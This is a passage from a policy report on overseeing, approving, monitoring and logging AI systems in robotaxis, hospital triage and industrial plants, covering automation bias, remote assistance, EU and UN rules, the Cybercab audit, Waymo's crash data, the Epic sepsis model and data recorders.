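Randomised studies also suggest that wrong AI output can mislead clinicians. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites one at several hospitals in which systematically biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3%. In a trial cited by *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, physicians followed a language model even when it was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a randomised simulation in breast imaging in which more training was strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09). Only 20 residents took part, and they read written cases instead of images, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

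According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, showing people the software's reasons doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice.

A human check can even add errors. Suppose the software is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, the person corrects a share $c$ of those errors, and the person wrongly overrules a share $r$ of the correct answers. The final error rate is

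$$e(1-c) + (1-e)\,r$$

With $e$ = 5%, $c$ = 20% and $r$ = 2%, the error rate rises from 5% to 5.9%. If the person catches 45% of errors, as the most experienced radiologists roughly did, it falls to about 4.7%. The 2% is an assumption that favors the human check, since the radiologists departed from correct suggestions far more often. A hospital that wants to know whether its check is useful has to measure both $c$ and $r$.

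### Too many alarms

People also miss warnings because there are so many of them. In a 2014 study, Barbara Drew and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day in intensive care. A nurse looking after two such beds would hear one about every four minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signalled an abnormal heart rhythm and judged 89% of them false.

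Control rooms can be quiet for long periods and then have a flood of alarms. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Under EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guideline, up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after an upset counts as manageable.

Testing one alarm at a time would not reveal this problem. A better test replays a whole incident on a simulator, with every secondary alarm, and records whether the operator finds the important one in time. It should also include the operator's other work, because a person who responds in 20 seconds when idle may take several minutes while dealing with another fault.

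### What remote staff can do

Robotaxi companies keep people on call in offices, sometimes in another country. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, was one of seven companies to answer questions from US Senator Edward Markey. Its staff can advise a truck but cannot drive it, and the truck does not have to follow the advice. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car detects and see its planned actions. Motional's staff see through the car's exterior cameras and sensors, and can approve its plan or suggest another path. Tesla goes further and lets staff drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

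Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one agent for about 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once. Agents answer one request, usually within seconds, and return to a shared pool rather than watching particular cars. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers.

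Markey's staff published the results as Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Its main findings were:

- All seven companies refused to say how often remote staff intervene.
- Only Waymo uses staff overseas. They make up half its agents, work in the Philippines, and need a local driving licence but not a US one.
- Typical one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo gave 150 for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility's worst case was 500, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.
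- No federal standard says how much delay is acceptable for remote assistance.
- Every company said its cars would reject dangerous advice.

The last assurance is doubtful because the NTSB found that a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin after an agent in Michigan wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. The refusal to disclose how often staff intervene is probably the most serious finding, since outsiders can't judge staffing without that figure.

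Transmission delays seem less important than queues, which can add minutes. At 25 miles an hour, a car travels 2.8 metres in 250 milliseconds, which matters a great deal to someone steering it remotely but much less to someone advising a stationary car. If 70 agents each need 20 seconds per request, together they can handle 210 requests a minute. When 3,000 cars each request help once an hour, only 50 requests arrive each minute. If a power cut makes 1,000 cars request help every three minutes, 333 requests arrive each minute, and after ten minutes more than 1,200 are waiting. The next car in line waits nearly six minutes. The request rates and handling time are invented, but San Francisco's outage produced this kind of backlog.

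Fatigue could slow the answers further. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. The letters don't include error rates by hour of shift, which would show whether the difference matters.

### Testing the fallback

When no answer comes, the car has to reach a safer state without help. Most of the companies say that their cars will pull over or stop if they lose the connection. A tester can check this on a track or in simulation:

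1. Cut the connection at awkward moments, such as while the car waits for an answer, halfway through a manoeuvre that an agent suggested, or in a tunnel.
2. Delay an agent's advice and put an obstacle in the suggested path before the advice arrives. The car should reject it.
3. Block the first few places where the car could pull over.
4. Record where the car stops, how long it stays there, and whether passengers can get help or leave safely.
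5. Repeat the test with many cars, including some that block others.

Where a car stops matters because a stationary car can be a hazard. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze simultaneously in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reported no injuries but mentioned videos of cars being hit from behind. Police blamed a "system failure" while the investigation continued (Reuters, 2026). China then suspended new Level 4 licences, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

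The length of a stop matters as much as its location. If 1,200 vehicles an hour use the lane, 40 drivers must notice the stationary car during a two-minute stop, and 2,400 during a two-hour stop. If one driver in 10,000 fails to react, the chance of a collision is 0.4% for the shorter stop and 21% for the longer one. A fallback test that ends when the car comes to rest therefore leaves out most of the risk.

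Failures can also coincide. San Francisco's outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so cars could need more help just as their connections got worse. Stanford CIS noted that some stalled robotaxis blocked others, so staff may have to move them in a particular order. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake. Emergency crews can't be the fallback in such a crisis. In Austin, a police officer had to leave the response to a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*.

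### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
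- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The Act's high-risk list includes emergency triage software and AI safety components in electricity, gas and water supply. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval law, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly.

The article doesn't require a person to approve every decision. It also sets no response time, catch rate or staffing level, so a company could provide a stop button and a training course without showing that anyone would press the button in time. Testers can measure the missing numbers by timing the steps that lead to an intervention and by inserting errors to see how many people catch.

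### Whether oversight is a real safeguard

Supporters of human oversight argue that people can use context that software lacks, and that someone must be able to stop a system that is doing harm. Critics reply that the person overseeing the system often just approves its proposals, which reassures the public without making anyone safer and leaves that person to take the blame. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* describes it as paradoxical that organisations adopt automation partly to remove human error and then bring people back to supervise it.

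The same paper cites European data protection guidance under which a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change a decision and should consider all relevant data. An English project to predict falls among older people shows how practice can fall far short of this. One proposal was for a care practitioner to read the case notes of everyone the software had flagged. Another was for staff to use a spreadsheet to remove people who had died or lived in care homes, which involves a person but doesn't check the prediction. Neither proposal would find anyone the software had wrongly rated as low-risk.

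Critics also have some evidence that people fail to benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own.

The critics seem right about fast decisions and about reviewers who see only what the software shows them. Avride's operators were trained and in the driver's seat, but the software could leave them too little time. The case for oversight is much stronger in a plant where an operator has several minutes, an independent gauge and permission to shut the process down. A regulator should ask for measurements of how often people catch errors and how quickly they respond before giving a company credit for human oversight.

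### Designs with measured support

The best evidence favours letting software take a simple protective action without waiting for a person. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without forward-collision warnings and automatic braking. Warnings alone reduced the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle in front by 27%, and warnings combined with automatic braking reduced it by 50%. This supports automatic braking when a collision is imminent, but it doesn't show that a robotaxi should stop wherever it is unsure, and what happened in Wuhan is a strong argument against that.

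Some evidence also supports reducing the number of alarms. Staff at Boston Medical Center cut audible alarms by 89% by changing the settings on their heart monitors, and they reported no harm to patients. The project had no randomised control group, and a hospital with sicker patients might not be able to cut as many alarms.

The evidence on second checks is mixed. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that people followed fewer wrong AI suggestions when the design made them think first, for example by asking them to decide before they saw the advice. The task was about the nutritional content of meals, and participants disliked the designs that worked best. A second reviewer can help if the two reviewers make independent mistakes. If each misses 20% of errors, both miss 4%. But two remote agents who look at the same obscured camera image will probably make the same mistake.

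Workload limits make sense given how queues and alarm floods build up, but the robotaxi companies have published no measurements of how staffing affects errors. They could measure this fairly cheaply by running drills in which requests arrive at several times the normal rate and recording when answers become late or wrong.

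## Approval before use and monitoring afterwards

Even after thorough testing, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release a system. Developers of driverless cars usually argue for release in a safety case, and in some countries a government reviewer has to accept the safety case first. Approval can come with conditions, such as limiting a car to daylight driving in one district until evidence from its use supports wider operation.

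### How a reviewer attacks a safety case

A safety case makes a claim, gives an argument for it and supports the argument with evidence. An invented example for a robotaxi service might read:

- **Claim:** the service poses no unreasonable risk at dark traffic signals.
- **Argument:** each car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car that is unsure asks a remote agent, and if no answer comes within a minute it pulls over.
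- **Evidence:** the cars had no collisions in 50,000 simulated crossings, 200 on a test track and 1,500 on public roads. Agents answered 99% of requests within 20 seconds.

The reviewer looks for ways the claim could be false even if the evidence is true. By the $3/n$ bound, 1,500 collision-free crossings are compatible with a collision rate as high as one in 500, so the claim rests mainly on the simulation. The reviewer would ask whether simulated and track results agreed, and whether any simulated driver ignored a dark signal. The agents' response times probably come from ordinary days, when few cars need help. None of the tests covered a citywide power cut, when hundreds of cars might have to pull over at once. The reviewer would also check that the company tested the version it wants to release.

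The company could run a drill with the whole fleet, or it could narrow the claim by promising to suspend service when more than ten signals fail. The promise is cheaper, but the company would need evidence that it would notice the failures and could get its cars off the road in time.

A safety case can also end up merely justifying what its authors already believed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40% of the hazards open.

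### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. Their technical content is largely the same, but Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they differ in legal effect. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, and is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to put it into law.

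According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), approval and monitoring both rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on evidence from the manufacturer. The manufacturer's duties are those in the proposal outlined earlier, including a safety management system and reports from service, with these conditions: auditors check the safety management system, the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible and that it understands their limits, and the authority or its assessor reviews the safety case.

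The authority can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests to check the documents, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of the draft template by the law firm Sidley.

An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the rules don't define this standard numerically. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* tells manufacturers to explain how they apply the concept and doesn't favour any one approach. One company might compare its cars with crash statistics, and another with a model of an attentive driver's reactions. This flexibility is useful while the science is unsettled, but it makes companies' safety cases hard to compare.

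UN Regulation No. 185 on driverless vehicles is still in its six-month objection period. Under the UN notice, it takes effect only if no more than one-fifth of the participating countries object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. China has published its own mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

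Officials are working on gaps in the rules. Papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) include a British one on what a car should do when expected remote support doesn't arrive, and a Japanese one on end-to-end software, whose failures are hard to reproduce or trace to a cause. Incidents in San Francisco and Wuhan showed the need for an emergency recovery plan for failures across a fleet, and the European Commission has since proposed requiring one.

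### Self-certification and the Cybercab

In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the Cybercab met all applicable standards. On the day service began, NHTSA opened an audit covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will consider how far Tesla's certification relied on a decision that some standards didn't apply.

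A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, described in CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026). NHTSA quotes the rule that service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control" and asks how the Cybercab complies. It also asks whether Tesla attached temporary controls to certify the car and, if so, how removing them fits with the ban on disabling required safety equipment. Finally, it requests any evidence that the car fails a standard, including tests Tesla considers invalid.

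Tesla answered after NHTSA moved the deadline to 30 October. Rivers (2026) reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version of Tesla's response is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential. Outsiders therefore can't judge the answers NHTSA received.

Amazon's Zoox, whose robotaxi also lacks a steering wheel, instead asked NHTSA for an exemption and got one in July for limited commercial use, according to Stan (2026) in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. Stan adds that NHTSA already proposes to drop the brake-pedal rule for vehicles that only software can drive. Xinhua notes in *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) that existing standards stay in force until such changes are final. The UN forum avoided this problem by amending about 90 older regulations when it adopted the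 new ones.

The audit is about equipment such as brakes and mirrors. No federal standard covers how well the software drives, so a Cybercab could meet every standard and still drive badly. NHTSA deals with bad driving after release, through defect investigations and recalls. In October it began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner's evidence was three links to video footage.

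### Arguments for each approach

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, makes the fullest case for self-certification. US law requires safety standards to be objective and measurable, so that any company can test its vehicle and know whether it passes. "Competent and careful" isn't measurable yet, and the UN template doesn't say how many test scenarios are enough. Review before release could also delay technology that saves lives. The group argues that no government has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth the template expects. It nonetheless supported adopting the template, and prefers that regulators audit safety cases without making approval a condition of release.

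Supporters of prior approval can reply that under self-certification the public may be the first to discover a fault. A company that has to submit its reasoning in advance also can't revise it after a crash to fit what happened. But if the tests are fixed, a company can tune its software to pass the known scenarios, and the software can still fail on slightly different ones.

Fixed tests make sense for brakes, where stopping distance covers most of what matters. For driving software, reviewing a safety case seems better than the current US system, where the company certifies nothing about how the software drives. The strongest objection is about expertise, since a regulator that can't rerun a simulation or question its assumptions would mostly be checking paperwork.

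### Medical software before release

The FDA reviews AI that counts as a medical device through one of three main routes. Most AI devices use the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo process, while the highest-risk devices need full premarket approval. The 510(k) route is quick, but it often involves no trial that measures patient outcomes.

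IDx-DR, an early autonomous device that the FDA authorised in 2018, had a stricter test. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist. In the trial by Michael Abràmoff and colleagues, it detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, against goals of 85% and 82.5% set in advance. This kind of trial works for one disease with an agreed reference test, but triage software has to deal with thousands of conditions, and doctors often disagree about the right answer.

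Since 2022, US law has let companies get FDA approval in advance for changes they expect to make to software after its initial approval, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, how the company will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Suppose a plan lets a company retrain a tool that spots strokes on brain scans if overall detection stays above 90% and falls by no more than 2 percentage points on any type of scanner. A new version raises overall detection from 92% to 94% but lowers it from 91% to 86% on one older type of scanner, so the company can't release it under the plan. Extending the tool from adults to children would be a new use and need a new review.

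Many health chatbots fall outside this system because the FDA's authority depends largely on what a product is intended to do. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. The exemption for decision-support software doesn't cover it, because that applies only to software for health professionals. A company that marketed the same chatbot as a way to decide whether to go to an emergency department would probably be selling a medical device. The FDA can consider advertising and other evidence as well as disclaimers, but software that many people use for triage currently doesn't need the review that a narrower product would.

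Emergency triage software counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act whether or not it is part of a device. Developers will have to design it for human oversight, manage its risks, document it and monitor it after sale. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI that is high-risk because it belongs to a regulated product, such as a medical device, the date is 2 August 2028. The Act lets developers of stand-alone triage systems assess their own compliance, which is closer to American self-certification than the Act's reputation suggests. But much triage software is also a medical device and needs an outside assessor under EU device law.

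### Watching a system in service

Incident reporting is the simplest form of monitoring, and what it captures depends on the threshold for a report. The UN template counts injuries that need medical attention, a criterion that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation says could include someone buying a bandage at a pharmacy. In the United States, NHTSA has sought to renew its crash-reporting rules for automated driving and lighten their requirements. A higher threshold means less reporting work but leaves out minor events that could reveal a pattern early.

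Reporting works less well for medical software, because a patient wrongly sent home may never learn that software was at fault. Boris Babic and colleagues examined US reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. They found 943 reports, and more than 98% concerned fewer than five products. The other products probably had more errors than were reported.

Near misses provide more data than crashes. A European Commission paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs tested warning measures on records of human driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a measure ranks a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5. The gap always shrinks just before a car hits the one in front, so a score like this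 may be a poor guide to how early the measure gives warning.

Drift detection looks for changes in the inputs or the results. A common measure for inputs is the population stability index:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the share of cases in group $i$ during testing and $a_i$ is the share now. Suppose a hospital tested a triage tool on a group of patients that was 10% children, 60% adults under 65 and 30% older adults. After a nearby children's clinic closes, the shares become 30%, 50% and 20%. The index is 0.28, above the 0.25 that analysts often treat as a large shift, so the hospital should check the tool's accuracy on children.

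The index can't show whether accuracy has fallen, which can happen even when the mix of patients stays the same, for instance because a new virus causes familiar symptoms. Checking results directly is slower. If a tool's miss rate rises from 10% to 20%, a hospital needs about 70 emergencies to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard test. At five emergencies a week, that takes 14 weeks. Successful warnings also distort the data, because a patient treated in time may never develop the predicted condition, which makes the alert look false.

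In shadow running, a new version of the system receives live data but has no control, and engineers compare its choices with those of the version in use. This is safe and realistic, but in a car it works only until the two versions first choose differently. If the new version would have braked and the old one didn't, the recording can't show how the driver behind would have reacted.

Regression tests rerun old cases after each update. If the old version passes 9,600 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one passes 9,700, the update may have fixed 250 failures and introduced 150 new ones. Engineers need to examine those 150 before release, because one of them could involve a child in the road. Passing these tests also doesn't prove that a fix works on the road. Waymo's cars kept driving past stopped school buses in Austin after a software update meant to prevent it.

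### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the most evidence from service of any robotaxi company in the United States. Its comparison through June 2026 covers 271 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. The count includes crashes regardless of fault. These percentages, with the published differences of 55 and 357 crashes, imply the following numbers:

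| Crash type | Expected at human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78% to 86% |

The intervals here allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark. Waymo's researchers build that benchmark from police-reported crashes in the same areas, adjusting for where the cars drive and for unreported minor injuries. In an earlier version published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which covered 56.7 million miles, they found 85% fewer serious crashes, with an interval from 39% to 99%. The extra miles since then have made the result much more certain.

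Critics mainly object that the average human driver is too easy a comparison, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. If sober drivers in modern cars crashed half as often as the average driver, Waymo's reduction would still be about 90% for serious crashes and 64% for airbag crashes. The benchmark would have to be off by much more than that to reverse the result.

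The figures have other limitations. Waymo does the analysis itself and chooses where and when to operate. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. The figures also pool many software versions, so they can't show that the latest update is as safe as earlier ones. They leave out harm that doesn't involve a crash, such as blocking a fire engine, and they don't measure the safety of other companies' cars.

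There is not yet enough data to tell whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, although that rate includes rural roads and motorways. Waymo's cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another driver then hit the rider. Neither account suggests that Waymo's software caused the death, but a comparison that ignores fault has to count both. Two deaths where about three would be expected is compatible with a true rate anywhere from a twelfth of the national average to more than double it. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but proving it will take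 several times as many miles.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have been less successful at checking their software in use. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, included in its software a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model with little independent evidence that it worked. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

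Of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis, the model missed 1,709 (67%) at the alert threshold the hospital used. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and only 12% of those involved sepsis. Of the patients it caught, 183 had not already received timely antibiotics, so it gave clinicians new information about only 7% of the sepsis cases. Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. The objection was fair about one hospital's settings, but it also meant that a hospital couldn't rely on Epic's published accuracy.

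In 2022 Epic changed the model's definition of sepsis and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients. A later Michigan study, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues in 2024, found that the original model performed well when scores from the whole hospital stay were counted, but about as well as chance on scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent accuracy came from detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis. A hospital that monitors only overall accuracy would miss this fault.

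More US hospitals now say they check their predictive models. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of US hospitals used such models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. In the 2024 survey, according to the federal health IT office, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated accuracy, 74% evaluated bias and 79% monitored models after introducing them. These figures are self-reported, and a single annual check of overall accuracy could count as monitoring. Nong and colleagues also found that hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to test models locally, so patients at poorer hospitals may be the least protected from a model that doesn't work for them.

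## Recording what the system did

Monitoring a system and investigating it after an injury both require that someone has kept the data. An investigator has to establish which version of the software was running, what it sensed, which options it evaluated, what it did, whom it notified, and who could have intervened. The table lists records that would show this.

| Question | Vehicle | Triage software | Plant controller |
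|---|---|---|---|
| Which version? | Software version stored with each event | Model version, instructions and alert threshold | Model file and change records |
| What did it sense? | Camera, radar and lidar data | Patient data as they stood at that moment | Sensor readings |
| What options did it weigh? | Paths the planner considered | Scores for each urgency level | Settings it rejected, with its confidence |
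| What did it do? | Steering, braking and speed | The exact rating or advice | Commands sent and actual valve positions |
| Whom did it tell? | Requests to the driver or remote staff | When an alert appeared and who opened it | Alarm log |
| Who could step in? | Driver monitoring, remote staff's replies | Staff on duty, overrides and reasons | Operator actions and control mode |
| Usual gaps | Minor impacts, rejected paths | Original inputs, model version | Small changes, rejected settings |

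### Crash recorders and the DSSAD

Many cars already have an event data recorder (EDR), which saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) explains that these recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags. Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist may therefore leave no record.

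The reason is the difference in weight. Under UN Regulation No. 160, which EUR-Lex publishes, one trigger is a change in the car's speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. If a car of mass $M$ travelling at speed $v$ hits a person of mass $m$ and carries them along, it slows by

$$\Delta v = \frac{m}{M+m}\,v$$

A 2,000 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 40 km/h slows by about 1.4 km/h, far below the trigger for recording. The regulation has other triggers, such as the deployment of a pop-up bonnet to protect pedestrians, but not every car has one. The regulation also excludes video, location, date and time from the record.

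The Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) covers what the software did, whether or not the car crashed. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) gives the basic reason for having one, which is that the driving system could be the only witness to a collision. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes two kinds of data:

- **Time-stamped events** include switching the system on or off, leaving the approved operating conditions, and starting a fallback.
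- **Time-series data** cover the period around a trigger such as a collision, and include the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors.

In April 2026 the UN's working group on recorders agreed that the time-series data must include images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the change corrected a blank field in the draft, and a May entry there lists it among the amendments to the text awaiting June's vote. At 25 miles an hour, a car covers about 78 metres in 7 seconds, so the images should usually show how a collision developed. They would be less useful for a car that stalls for ten minutes at a dark traffic signal, or for a second manoeuvre that starts 8 seconds after a crash and doesn't set off its own trigger.

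The EU's existing rule for fully automated vehicles, also on EUR-Lex, lists events in more detail. Its 17 types include collisions, system failures, emergency manoeuvres, requests to a remote operator and the operator's replies. For each event, the car must store the date, time, GPS position, software version and, where appropriate, the reason. It must store ordinary lane changes only if they happen within 30 seconds before something more serious, such as a collision.

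The data must survive a crash and remain readable without the car's main power supply. When storage is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. The rule recommends room for 2,500 timestamps, which it treats as six months of use, or about 14 a day. A robotaxi that works 16 hours a day, requests help once an hour and gets a reply each time would record 32 timestamps a day from those exchanges alone and start overwriting the oldest after 11 weeks.

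Timestamps need to be accurate only to within a second. The car must preserve the order of events that share a timestamp, so the sequence of events in its log should be reliable. But when the log is matched to footage from a street camera, a one-second error could misplace a car travelling at 25 miles an hour by 11 metres, even if the camera's clock is perfect.

The rules on access to the data are less settled. Guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs requires DSSAD data to be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the data are stored in the car or elsewhere. A person in the car must be able to see on its display when automated driving went on or off, though access to the exact times is limited. The draft UN template gives "authorized entities" access to the data, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the template doesn't define who these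 are or what legal process they need.

The working group had also not agreed on fire-resistant storage as of February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). It had put off deciding which crash-recorder rules should apply to automated vehicles, because of the overlap with the DSSAD.

### Medical records and chatbot answers

Hospital record systems usually log who opened or changed a patient's file. This isn't enough to reconstruct a triage decision, because the file may have changed since. Suppose a nurse enters an oxygen level of 97% at 14:02, the software rates the patient as non-urgent at 14:05, and the nurse corrects the reading to 89% at 14:20. An investigator who reruns the software on the corrected file will probably get an urgent rating and may conclude that someone ignored it. The hospital needs to keep a copy of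 the inputs as the software received them.

The log also needs the model version, the alert threshold, the exact output and the clinician's response. An entry reading "alert dismissed" doesn't show whether the clinician disagreed with the alert, had already started treatment or was clearing a backlog. Recording a reason helps, but if staff have to pick one from a menu for every alert, many will pick whatever is quickest.

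A chatbot's original answer is especially important to record because an investigator may be unable to reproduce it. The company may have replaced the model or changed its hidden instructions, and the answer may have depended on earlier conversations. Most chatbots also choose their words partly at random.

Turning off that randomness doesn't fully solve the problem. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt 1,000 times to an open model with the randomness setting at zero and got 80 different answers. The server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. This changes the rounding and occasionally changes which word the model chooses. After they rewrote the calculations so that batch size had no effect, all 1,000 answers were identical. A company could therefore offer reproducible answers,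 though generating them would be somewhat slower.

Without a record of the original run, a rerun that shows no error is weak evidence that the system worked correctly the first time. If a chatbot under-triages a case 20% of the time, the probability that ten reruns are all correct is $0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$. For consumer products there may be no hospital record, only the user's chat history and whatever the company keeps.

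### Plant logs and their clocks

A chemical plant generally has better records than a hospital or a car. A database called a process historian stores readings and valve positions, often for years, and a separate log lists alarms and operators' responses.

To save space, many historians store a new value only when it differs from the last one by more than a set amount. If that amount is 1 percentage point, the record will show a steady valve even when the controller is moving it back and forth by half a point every few seconds. The historian also won't contain the settings a learned controller evaluated and rejected unless engineers add them. For a program like Google's cooling controller, which discards low-confidence actions, a rise in discarded actions could be an early sign of trouble.

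Logs can show events in the wrong order if their clocks disagree. Suppose a high-level alarm sounds at 14:00:10 and the controller opens a drain valve in response at 14:00:30. If the historian's clock is 40 seconds slow, it will record the valve movement at 13:59:50, and the response will look like a possible cause of the alarm. If both logs contain the same event, such as a pump stopping, investigators can measure the difference between its two recorded times and correct for it. One shared event is enough if the error is constant, but correcting for drift takes at least two.

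After the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, investigators spent much effort aligning records from unsynchronised equipment. Their report recommended synchronised recorders, and North American grid rules now require certain recorders to keep time to within 2 milliseconds.

### Article 12, the ethical black box and IEEE 7001

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by the developer and the organisation using it. The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, so a developer of triage software could comply without storing everything in the table above.

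Other articles require developers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. That is short for medicine, because the log could be gone before the hospital hears of a problem. In England, for example, an injured patient normally has three years to start a claim.

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", a flight recorder for robots and other autonomous systems that continuously stores sensor data and relevant information about the system's internal state. They argued that investigators would need it to find out why a robot caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it. The proposal suits a robot that chooses between a few explicit rules, because the recorder can store which rule applied. A neural network's internal state is a huge set of numbers that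 may not explain a decision on its own, but engineers can rerun the decision if the inputs and the exact model are stored.

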